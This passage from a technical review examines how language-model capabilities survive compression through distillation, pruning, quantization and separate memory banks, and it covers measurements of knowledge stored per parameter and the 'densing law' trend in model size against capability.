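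Other results outside the training domain are mixed. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) found that training on long mathematics solutions consistently helped with other kinds of reasoning, while short solutions helped little or not at all. In *EKLAV* (2026), which concerns ranking tables by relevance, students that learned the teacher's full reasoning did better than students that learned only the answers on every test within the training domain, but worse on three of the four tests outside it.

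The strongest results for a small model come from a recipe that combines both methods. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on solutions from larger models and then applied reinforcement learning. They compared it with other models on a mathematics contest (AIME 2026), programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and GPQA-Diamond:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
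|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 87.6 |

Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, points out that the other models' scores come from various reports and leaderboards, so small differences mean little. VibeThinker-3B also solved new problems. On programming contests from April and May 2026, 123 of its 128 submissions passed on the first attempt, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

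Xu and colleagues propose that reasoning with checkable answers can be compressed into a small core, while knowledge needs parameters in proportion to its amount. This is close to the memorisation account. Their earlier model, with 1.5 billion parameters, shows a similar imbalance. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that it scored 74.4 on the 2025 AIME but only 46.7 on GPQA-Diamond, where it was 20 to 40 points behind the leading models.

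Contest mathematics and programming are favourable cases because millions of answers can be checked automatically during training. A small model can also make up for its size by writing more, since it uses its weights again for each token. VibeThinker-3B was trained with up to 64,000 tokens of context. Its scores therefore show that 3 billion parameters are enough for this kind of reasoning if the model can work at length, but they don't show that reasoning in general needs so few parameters.

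GPQA-Diamond is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, scores on it rose by 13 points after training on mathematics alone, so the benchmark tests reasoning too. Qwen3.5-4B scored six points higher than VibeThinker-3B on it with only a third more parameters, which suggests that part of VibeThinker's gap to the largest models comes from its training rather than its size.

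## Pruning, quantization and the storage of facts

Pruning removes some of a trained network's weights, and quantization stores weights at lower precision. The rest of the network stays as it was, so researchers can test which abilities fail first. Factual recall usually suffers early, while the ability to find an answer in the prompt lasts much longer. But arithmetic also suffers early, so the early damage includes some skills as well as stored facts.

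### Compressing six weights

A layer with three inputs and two neurons has six weights. The table shows what three kinds of compression do to them, and what the layer then outputs when every input is 1:

| Version | First neuron | Second neuron | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70, −0.12, 0.36 | 0.08, −0.66, 0.48 | 0.94, −0.10 |
| Pruned | 0.70, 0, 0.36 | 0, −0.66, 0.48 | 1.06, −0.18 |
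| 4-bit | 0.7, −0.1, 0.4 | 0.1, −0.7, 0.5 | 1.0, −0.1 |
| Ternary | 0.4, 0, 0.4 | 0, −0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0 |

The pruned version lacks the two weights closest to zero. The 4-bit version stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7, to be multiplied by a shared scale of 0.1. The ternary version allows only −1, 0 and 1, and its scale is the average size of the original weights, 0.4. A choice among three values takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits, so people often call ternary models 1.58-bit models.

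Removing the smallest weights is not always best. If the second input were usually ten times as large as the others, the weight of −0.12 would affect the first neuron more than either of its other weights. Common pruning methods therefore run sample text through the network and remove the weights that change each layer's outputs least. One of them, SparseGPT, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones.

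Rounding can happen after training or during it. To train a model for low precision, the training program keeps a precise copy of every weight, runs the network with rounded versions, and applies its adjustments to the precise copies. If it adjusted the rounded weights directly, most adjustments would be too small to move a weight from one allowed value to the next.

### Which abilities fail first

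Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned language models with up to 33 billion parameters, without retraining them. For each task, they looked for the largest share of weights they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value:

| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Answering trivia questions from memory | 30% |
| Answering web users' questions from memory | 40% |
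| Answering trivia questions with a supporting text | 50% |
| Answering search queries with a supporting text | 60% |
| Learning a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Answering from a text that contradicts a known fact | 70% |

Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same pattern, so it isn't specific to pruning. The pattern fits the memorisation account, but the abilities that survived were simple, such as copying an answer out of a text, and none of the tasks required a long chain of reasoning.

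Longer problems give a different picture. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* quantized Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) gives these scores:

| Bits per weight | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
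| 16 | 63.4% | 56.8% |
| 4 | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 24.2% | 1.0% |

Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU. At 3 bits, the model kept nearly two thirds of its margin above that score but lost more than four fifths of its GSM8K score.

Part of this difference may come from the length of the answers. A model that gets each step right 93% of the time solves 56% of eight-step problems. If quantization lowers its per-step accuracy to 75%, it solves only 10%. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise attributes some failures to small errors that build up over a long answer. Fixes aimed at the stages where 2-bit models went wrong recovered much of the loss, so those models had kept more skill than their scores reflected.

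But length is only part of the explanation. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) tested small models at 4 bits on multiple-choice questions and found larger losses in the hard sciences than in the softer ones. Engineering was an exception, with a loss of only 3.3%, which the paper attributes to the engineering questions relying more on factual recall than on multi-step logic.

### Why more training makes rounding more harmful

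Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models and then rounded their weights. For models of the same size, rounding did more damage to those that had trained on more text. The increase in loss roughly followed

damage = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits per weight after rounding, and the other letters are fitted constants. The exponents a and b were similar, so the damage depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. Each bit removed multiplies it by the same factor.

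Beyond some point, more training makes the rounded model worse. Suppose that three successive doublings of the training data lower a model's loss from 3.00 to 2.90, 2.84 and 2.80, while the damage from rounding grows from 0.10 to 0.14, 0.20 and 0.27. The rounded model's loss then goes from 3.10 to 3.04, stays there, and rises to 3.07. (These figures are invented, but Kumar and colleagues observed such a reversal in their smallest models.)

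Their tentative explanation is that longer training packs more information into the weights, so an error in any weight does more harm. On that view, a model that compresses easily may be undertrained. The two larger OPT models that Jin and colleagues pruned were trained on about 14 and 5.5 tokens per parameter, whereas Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000. Their results may therefore overstate the share of weights that can be removed from current models.

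The training schedule may also contribute. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) cites work by Catalan-Tatjer and others in which rounding errors rose sharply once the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, began to fall. Longer training often coincides with a lower learning rate, so the amount of stored information is not the only possible cause.

### How few bits are enough

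A model can use very few bits per weight if it is trained with rounded weights. Kumar and colleagues found that lowering the precision in such training has an effect like reducing the parameter count, so extra parameters can make up for the missing bits. The practical question is which model works best in a given amount of memory. Four gigabytes, for example, can hold 2 billion parameters at 16 bits, 8 billion at 4 bits, or about 20 billion ternary parameters.

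The best precision is still in dispute. Earlier work put it at about 4 bits. ParetoQ, a later comparison, covered models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters, trained at 1 to 4 bits. According to *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026), ParetoQ found that ternary and 2-bit models were more accurate for their size than 1-bit or 4-bit ones. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) favours 1-bit weights for tasks that involve writing text.

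*Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes two further results from ParetoQ, both about training low-precision models. Models did better when about 90% of training used full precision and the rest used rounded weights, and models at 2 bits or below needed more text before they stopped improving.

Developers now use ternary weights in fairly large models. Models in the Bonsai family have up to 27 billion parameters and can reason in several steps, call software tools and process images. The largest would need about 5.3 gigabytes if all its weights were ternary, compared with 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Maple has 20 billion parameters and uses one billion of them for each token.

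A compressed model can perform well on such tasks even after losing many facts. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) found that a model had much less specialist knowledge after its weights were converted to ternary, although further training on a particular task could still bring its performance close to the original model's. An early MMLU score hid some of the damage because the model's preference for certain answer letters produced a plausible accuracy.

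### Counting stored facts in bits

To measure how much a model knows, researchers can train it on facts whose information content they have calculated. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) did this with biographies of invented people, such as Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996. A program chose each fact at random from a fixed list, and the wording varied between copies of a biography, so the model couldn't rely on one memorised paragraph.

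A birth date had 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, so storing one takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16.0 bits. There were 200 birth cities (7.6 bits), 300 universities (8.2), 100 subjects (6.6), 263 employers (8.0) and two pronouns (1.0). The city where a person worked followed from the employer, so it added no information. Each person's details came to about 48 bits, not counting the name.

The model's predictions show how many of these bits it has learned. Before training, it can at best give the right birth city a probability of 1 in 200. If it later gives the right city a probability of 1 in 4, two bits of uncertainty remain, so it has learned 5.6 of the 7.6 bits.

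Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. With 1,000 exposures, the figure hardly depended on the model's shape, and even transformers without any layers of neurons came close to it. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, but an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters stored just 1.3 times as much.

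Rounding trained models from 16 bits per parameter to 8 removed no measurable knowledge. The rounded models still stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, a quarter of what an 8-bit parameter could hold in principle. Rounding to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Rounding alone therefore removes unused space at first, but soon destroys facts.

### Why random text gives a higher figure

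Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on strings of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. To measure what a model had memorized, they subtracted the uncertainty remaining in its predictions from the total information in the dataset. As they enlarged the dataset, this difference rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

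The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Training at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the model used few of the additional bits for storage.

Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits:

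- **What counts as stored.** Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts about people. Their models also had to learn English sentences, and how to find a fact from a name in whatever wording it appeared. In the random strings, every token counted.
- **How long the model trained.** Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings in each. A dataset just large enough to fill the 6.86-million-parameter model would have appeared more than 50,000 times. However, Allen-Zhu and Li doubted that much more than 1,000 exposures would have raised their figure.
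- **What the estimate represents.** Morris and colleagues took the largest amount that a model stored from any of several datasets. Even this is a lower limit, since better training might store more.

The figure can also be much lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to random labels, using a different kind of transformer, and measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter. No single capacity applies to every architecture and kind of data.

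### What seven billion parameters could hold

The measurements suggest that a model with 7 billion parameters could store far less than the 14 gigabytes that its weights take up at 16 bits each:

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Total for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 25 billion bits (3.2 GB) |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 14 billion bits (1.8 GB) |
| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 7 billion bits (0.9 GB) |
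| Biographies, rounded to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 4.9 billion bits (0.6 GB) |

Fourteen billion bits is enough to store the details of about 290 million invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Those sources contain up to 20.5 billion words, so the estimate implies less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word, which is hard to check.

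Real training data is less favourable than biographies repeated 1,000 times. When seven eighths of the training text was useless and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. With a special token before the useful text, the drop was only a factor of two, because the models learned which text contained facts that recurred. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) nevertheless uses 2 to 4 bits as background for estimating the sizes of released models from the facts they recall.

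A model with a trillion parameters could hold about 2 trillion bits, over a hundred times the estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks. Encyclopaedic facts alone therefore don't explain the size of the largest models. The other parameters may hold rarer facts or the many small features that make up a skill, or they may do little.

A large model can't store most of its training text word for word. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens can store only about one five-hundredth of a bit per token. Morris and colleagues found that small models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. When trained on still more text, they memorised less of it and predicted new text better. One possible reason is that a model at capacity has to use the same parameters for many passages, which favours patterns the passages share.

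### Facts in low-precision weights

By the counting argument of Adler and Shavit, a ternary weight can't hold more than 1.58 bits, so a model that uses 2 bits per parameter must lose something when its weights become ternary. Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured how much, using biographies similar to those of Allen-Zhu and Li and models with up to 50 million parameters. For models with about 25 million parameters, they measured these amounts of knowledge, in bits per parameter:

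| Precision | Rounded after training | Trained at this precision, standard schedule | Trained at this precision, better schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | – | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8-bit | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4-bit | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3-bit | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Rounding a trained model's weights to fewer than 4 bits removed all measurable knowledge, yet models trained at 3 bits stored about half as much as a 16-bit model could. Rounding is therefore a poor way to find 3-bit weights that hold the same facts, and its failure doesn't show how much 3-bit weights can hold.

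The ternary models scored low on the standard schedule mainly because of a training failure. They first learned many facts, then appeared to lose most of them while the learning rate was falling slowly. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced this to birth months, which the models never learned to predict. Training kept enlarging the output weights for the twelve months, and the models' predictions became far too confident. When the researchers removed the months, or made them predictable from first names, the collapse disappeared. Keeping the learning rate high and reducing it quickly at the end also prevented the collapse.

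The models' other predictions barely changed during the collapse, and another estimate of memory did not drop, so Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the models actually lost. The comparison on the better schedule is more useful. The ternary models trained on that schedule kept about a quarter of the 16-bit capacity at every size tested. The formula Kumar and colleagues fitted to training loss predicts nearly the same fraction, although they trained no models below 3 bits.

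Models with fewer bits per weight can still store facts efficiently. On the better schedule, the 4-bit model held 0.31 bits of knowledge per bit of storage, compared with 0.10 for the 16-bit model. The ternary model held at most 0.26, since some of its layers used 4 bits. In this experiment, 4-bit weights therefore stored slightly more knowledge than ternary weights in a file of a given size, even though ParetoQ reports better general accuracy for ternary and 2-bit models.

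The usual measures would not have revealed most of this loss of knowledge. On the standard schedule, the 25-million-parameter ternary model's perplexity (e raised to the power of its loss) was only 1.6 times that of the 16-bit model, but its measured knowledge was one-eleventh as large.

### Removing memorised text from the weights

If memorised text and general skill use different weights, it should be possible to remove one and keep the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tried this on OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025).

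The method measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights change in a particular direction, which is called the curvature in that direction. Suppose that changing the weights in one direction adds 1 to the loss on each of 1,000 texts, while changing them in another direction adds 50 to the loss on a single memorised text and nothing on the rest. The average increase is 1 for the first direction and 0.05 for the second. Averaging over many texts therefore separates directions that affect the loss on many texts from directions that affect it on only a few.

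Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages from the inputs to each weight matrix and the training signals coming back from its outputs. In three late layers, they kept the directions that accounted for 60% of the total curvature and removed the others. They used memorised texts to choose the layers, but chose the directions without information about which texts the model had memorised.

Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word. Afterwards, it could complete 3.4%. Other abilities changed by very different amounts:

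| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a supporting text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but barely changed for naming a country's largest city. One would expect this if common facts use widely shared directions and rare ones use their own.

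The loss of arithmetic was surprisingly specific. On a problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on university-level mathematics questions fell by a third, while its score on computer science questions stayed the same.

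The model's arithmetic was more fragile than its logic, but Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether it had memorised many sums or had a precise mechanism for arithmetic that relied on rarely used directions. People have written networks that add with ten parameters, but a language model may still use many narrow parts to do addition.

The edit supports the idea that logical reasoning and rare facts depend on partly different weights. It did not make the model smaller, because the edited matrices kept their original dimensions. Perplexity on ordinary text also rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the removed directions had some general use. Merullo and colleagues suggest that their results might lead to smaller models specialised in reasoning, but they did not train one.

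Yang, Gao and Wu, in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to separate knowledge from reasoning without changing any weights. They asked 15 models to answer each MMLU question immediately and again after reasoning step by step. They treated the immediate score as a measure of knowledge and the improvement after reasoning as a measure of reasoning. The immediate score rose from 53.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 79.5% for the 32-billion-parameter one, while the effect of reasoning went only from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 1.5.

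They conclude that size helps knowledge more than reasoning, but their measure makes this result likely. A larger model gives fewer wrong immediate answers, which leaves reasoning less to improve. Training also matters. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason, corrected 55% of its wrong immediate answers, compared with 34% for the ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

### Keeping facts in a separate memory

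Developers can store facts separately during training instead of removing them from a finished model. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple, 2025) does this by combining a small language model with a much larger bank of extra neurons.

The researchers first sorted 3.2 billion documents by topic into 16 broad groups, then divided each into 16 smaller groups, and so on. In their main setup, each of the 16 broad groups had its own block of 256 neurons per layer, each of the 256 groups at the next level had 64, and each of the 4,096 groups below that had 16. To answer a question about chemistry, the model would load the block for the matching group at each level. A block changed during training only when the model processed documents from that block's group, so text about cooking could not overwrite facts about chemical elements.

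A model with 160 million parameters loaded 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion. The researchers compared it with ordinary models on tests that need specific facts and tests that rely more on common knowledge and reading:

| Model | Specific knowledge | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 34.1% | 45.9% |
| The same with a fixed block of 18 million parameters | 35.7% | 47.9% |
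| The same with blocks chosen by topic | 40.3% | 48.7% |
| 410 million parameters | 40.9% | 52.3% |

The models with additional blocks trained on twice as much text, so the fairest baseline is the model with a fixed block. Compared with that model, choosing blocks by topic added 4.6 points on specific knowledge but only 0.8 on common knowledge. The small model almost matched the larger one on specific facts but remained 3.6 points behind on the other tests. Looking up facts elsewhere therefore replaced some of the missing parameters, but not the ones that mattered for common knowledge and reading.

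The effect was largest for rare facts. A 1.4-billion-parameter model gave the correct atomic number for only 17% of the elements that appeared least often in its training text. With a memory bank, it got 83% right. When the researchers blocked the most relevant sixteenth of a smaller model's memory bank, that model's accuracy across all elements dropped from 70% to 20%, which shows that much of this knowledge was in the expected blocks.

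The small system has nearly 4.8 billion parameters, including its bank. The method reduces how many of them must be in fast memory at once, but it does not compress the facts.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (DeepSeek and Peking University, 2026) describes Engram, a large table that stores numbers for short sequences of tokens rather than whole topics. The model uses the last few tokens as an address and retrieves the numbers stored there. It can thus get the meaning of a familiar name or phrase from the table instead of computing it over several layers. A 27-billion-parameter model with such a table outperformed a mixture-of-experts model of the same size that used the same amount of computation.

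The model did best when its parameters were divided between the table and the rest of the network, and worse when either had too many. The paper's analysis suggests that the table frees the early layers from reconstructing fixed phrases, which leaves more of the network's depth for reasoning. This supports part of the memorisation account, since fixed associations seem to take up layers that could do other work. But the model still needed many parameters outside the table to perform at its best, so a small core was not enough.

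### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

A programming assistant does not need to know Roman history, so if each skill had its own neurons, one could keep the neurons for programming and delete the others. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tests how far this works, and is the most direct test so far of whether shared representations limit compression.

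The first experiments used small networks trained on strings of ones and zeros. In each string, six control bits selected one or more groups of three bits from the other 18, and the network had to output whether the selected groups contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned two families of tasks, each made up of three simple tasks and their combination.

The researchers measured how much each neuron mattered to one of the combined tasks, removed the least important neurons, and trained the network briefly on that task to repair the damage. They removed as many neurons as they could while keeping the network able to do the task. They could often still recover some performance on the other family's combined task, so the two tasks shared neurons. How much they shared varied greatly with the random starting weights, and in some networks the tasks were separate enough for pruning to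 remove one completely.

Further training could also undo the sharing. Michaud and colleagues trained the networks on the wanted task with a penalty that pushed all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero. They could then remove more neurons, and the networks did not regain the ability to do the unwanted task at any level of pruning. The shared neurons had therefore made simple pruning less effective, but they did not firmly limit how small the networks could be made.

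A narrow skill may still require broad training. In a larger version of the puzzle, 27 of 40 networks learned a task involving 16 bits when they were also trained on its four simpler parts. None of 40 networks trained only on the full task learned it within 2 billion examples. A small specialised model could therefore be possible even if nobody can train it directly, which is a reason to train a general model and then cut it down.

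Michaud and colleagues tried this on two more realistic tasks. One was recognising handwritten even digits, for which they started with a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons. Pruning this network took less data than distillation or training from scratch to reach 97% accuracy at a given size. Pruning also produced smaller networks; the other methods could not reliably reach that accuracy with fewer than 25 neurons.

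In one experiment, researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to predict Python code. Its loss rose quickly as they removed neurons, but a moderate amount of training on Python brought it back down, even after they removed up to 80% of the neurons in its MLP layers. For the same model size and amount of data, pruning and retraining did better than distilling a new model from Llama-3.1-8B.

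After some retraining, models that had lost random neurons predicted Python about as well as models that had lost the neurons judged least important to it. Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons. Retraining could also have rebuilt the skill in the remaining neurons, in which case the result is weaker evidence of where the skill was before. Their estimate of each neuron's importance was also only moderately accurate, and a better one might have found a more useful set to keep.

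They did not test what else the Python model could still do, or whether the digit network could still recognise odd digits, so the evidence that pruning leaves unwanted skills in the network comes only from the puzzle networks. They also did not measure whether any of these networks represented more features than it had dimensions, so the sharing they found may not come from superposition.

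## Released models: size and capability over time

Since 2023, the number of parameters a model needs for a given benchmark score has fallen quickly, while the leading open models (those whose weights anyone can download) have kept growing. Better training methods make small models as good as last year's large ones, and developers apply them to larger models too. However, models of a given size recall about as many obscure facts as models of that size did three years ago.

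### Total and active parameters

An ordinary, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides its layers of neurons into many groups called experts. For each token, a small part of the network called the router scores the experts, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count, the number of parameters used for each token, determines how much computation each token takes.

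The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters in total but uses only 104 billion of them, or 3.7%, on each token, which it routes among 896 experts, as arxiviq reports in *Kimi K3*. At 4 bits per weight, the model would fill 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 top gaming graphics cards could hold. A year earlier, the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) described a model with a trillion parameters, and the year before that Meta's largest open model was dense:

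| Release | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 0.2 TB |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 0.5 TB |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.4 TB |

The total parameter count grew sevenfold in two years, doubling about every nine months, while the number of parameters active per token fell by three quarters. The growth has therefore been mostly in parameters that the model doesn't use for a given token.

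Most companies with closed models don't publish the models' sizes. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls Kimi K3 the first open model larger than the original GPT-4, but OpenAI has never confirmed the usual figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4.

### The same score with fewer parameters

Measuring the opposite trend requires pairs of models with similar scores and known sizes. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index that accounts for the difficulty of each. In a table from May 2026, Epoch AI gave a score of 145.8 to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, released by Alibaba in July 2025. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters and came out seven months later, scored 144.9. Total size fell by a factor of 6.7, and the number of active parameters fell from 22 billion to 3 billion. Each score is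 uncertain by several points, so the two models may not be exactly equal. For comparison, the first version of GPT-4 scored 126.0.

Among the largest models, too, a newer model has outscored a larger, older one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index to find when a closed model first reached each open model's score. A closed model first reached Kimi K3's score in the spring of 2026, 95 days before Kimi K3's weights came out. None reached the score of Ergo, an open model that Amazon released in December 2026, until June 2026. Ergo, which came out about four months after Kimi K3, must therefore have scored higher, though it has only 1.1 trillion parameters, 39% as many as Kimi K3.

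### How the densing law measures this trend

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) introduced capability density, which compares a model's size with the size that a standard model would need for the same score. They calculated it in four steps:

1. They trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on varying amounts of text. From these they fitted a curve for how the loss on test answers falls with parameters and training tokens.
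2. They used larger, well-trained models to fit a second curve, which converts that loss into a test score. This curve is S-shaped because scores level off near random guessing at one end and near the maximum at the other.
3. For any other model, they took its test score and worked backwards through both curves. This gave its effective size, the number of parameters that a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would need to get the same score.
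4. They divided the effective size by the actual size.

MiniCPM-3-4B has 4 billion parameters and had a density of about 3, meaning it scored as well as a reference model with about 12 billion. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, so a reference model could match it with less than a tenth of the parameters.

The scores came from five benchmarks that cover general knowledge, logic puzzles, mathematics and programming. Xiao and colleagues included 29 open base models, meaning models that had not yet had further training to follow instructions. They then fitted a line to the highest densities over time:

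ln ρ_max = At + B

Here ρ_max is the highest density at time t (in days). A was about 0.0073, so the highest density doubled every ln 2 / 0.0073 ≈ 95 days. The later version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

Fourteen months is four doublings at that rate. If the best model for some level of capability has 70 billion parameters today, the trend predicts the following:

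| Months from now | Relative density | Parameters needed | Memory at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 70 billion | 140 GB |
| 3.5 | 2 | 35 billion | 70 GB |
| 7 | 4 | 17.5 billion | 35 GB |
| 10.5 | 8 | 8.8 billion | 17.5 GB |
| 14 | 16 | 4.4 billion | 8.8 GB |

The two recent pairs of models roughly fit this rate. From 235 billion parameters, the trend predicts 59 billion after seven months, and Qwen 3.5 Flash had 35 billion. From Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, it predicts about 1.2 trillion after four months, and Ergo had 1.1 trillion. Two pairs are too few to establish a rate, and both include models with further training, which the law does not cover.

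Compressing finished models has contributed little to the trend. Xiao and colleagues compared several pruned or distilled models with the larger models they came from. Only one, Gemma-2-9B, had a higher density than its original. The others lost proportionally more capability than parameters, possibly because their developers did not train them long enough after shrinking them.

### Where the gains in density come from

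Density can rise through longer training alone, without any improvement in design or data quality. The method compares every model with reference models trained on a trillion tokens, and newer models train on far more. The scaling formula of Busbridge and colleagues, which predicts loss on web text, can be used to estimate the effect. By that formula, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens matches one with about 18 billion trained on a trillion, so its density would be 2.2. Even unlimited text of the same kind would only raise it to about 3.5.

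Most of the later gain must have come from something other than more text, such as cleaner text with more mathematics and code, or training that resembled the tests. Llama-1 trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, more than the reference models are assumed to have used, yet its density was below 0.1.

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers tune their models to benchmarks, and that test questions can leak into training data. A modest advantage from either could look like a large gain in density, because loss falls slowly with size. For example, if the size-dependent part of the loss is proportional to 1/N^0.3, where N is the number of parameters, a reference model needs 1.4 times as many parameters to reduce that part by 10%.

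The estimated densities and their growth rate also depend on the choice of reference models and benchmarks. The largest reference model trained for the loss curve had 828 million parameters, but Gemma-2-9B's density of about 3 implies an effective size of about 27 billion, over 30 times as large.

There is also no reason to expect the rate to stay constant. On MMLU, density grew 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT than before it, which the paper attributes partly to greater investment. At the current rate, a model with 68 million parameters would match the score of the 70-billion-parameter model in the table in just under three years. Those 68 million parameters would also have to store any facts needed for that score.

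### How far behind small and open models are

Another measure of progress at a fixed size is how long models that run on consumer hardware take to match the best models. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, were 6 to 12 months behind the best models of any size. EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

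Judging by Qwen 3.5 Flash, the gap was similar in early 2026. At 4 bits per weight, its 35 billion parameters take up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on a card with 32 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's o3 had scored higher on Epoch AI's index ten months earlier. But Qwen's score is for the version Alibaba hosts, and a 4-bit copy might do somewhat worse.

Open models of any size are closer to the frontier, though the gap depends on what one measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates, and Raschka's is the most recent:

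| Date | What was compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | General progress index (Raschka) | 3 months |

Raschka's figure is for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which on December 3 matched the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. For Ergo, the gap was 177 days. Both gaps are measured between release dates, and developers may have had stronger private models earlier.

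The lag of the best open models behind the frontier is weak evidence about compression, because those models are enormous. The lag of models that run on a gaming card is better evidence, since the card's memory limits their size. Epoch AI cautions that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so their lag in everyday use may be longer. The many-features account would also predict a longer lag in everyday use.

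### Recall of obscure facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026, since revised), Bojie Li argues that the densing law does not apply to facts, because a model cannot use reasoning to work out facts such as the year a particular museum opened.

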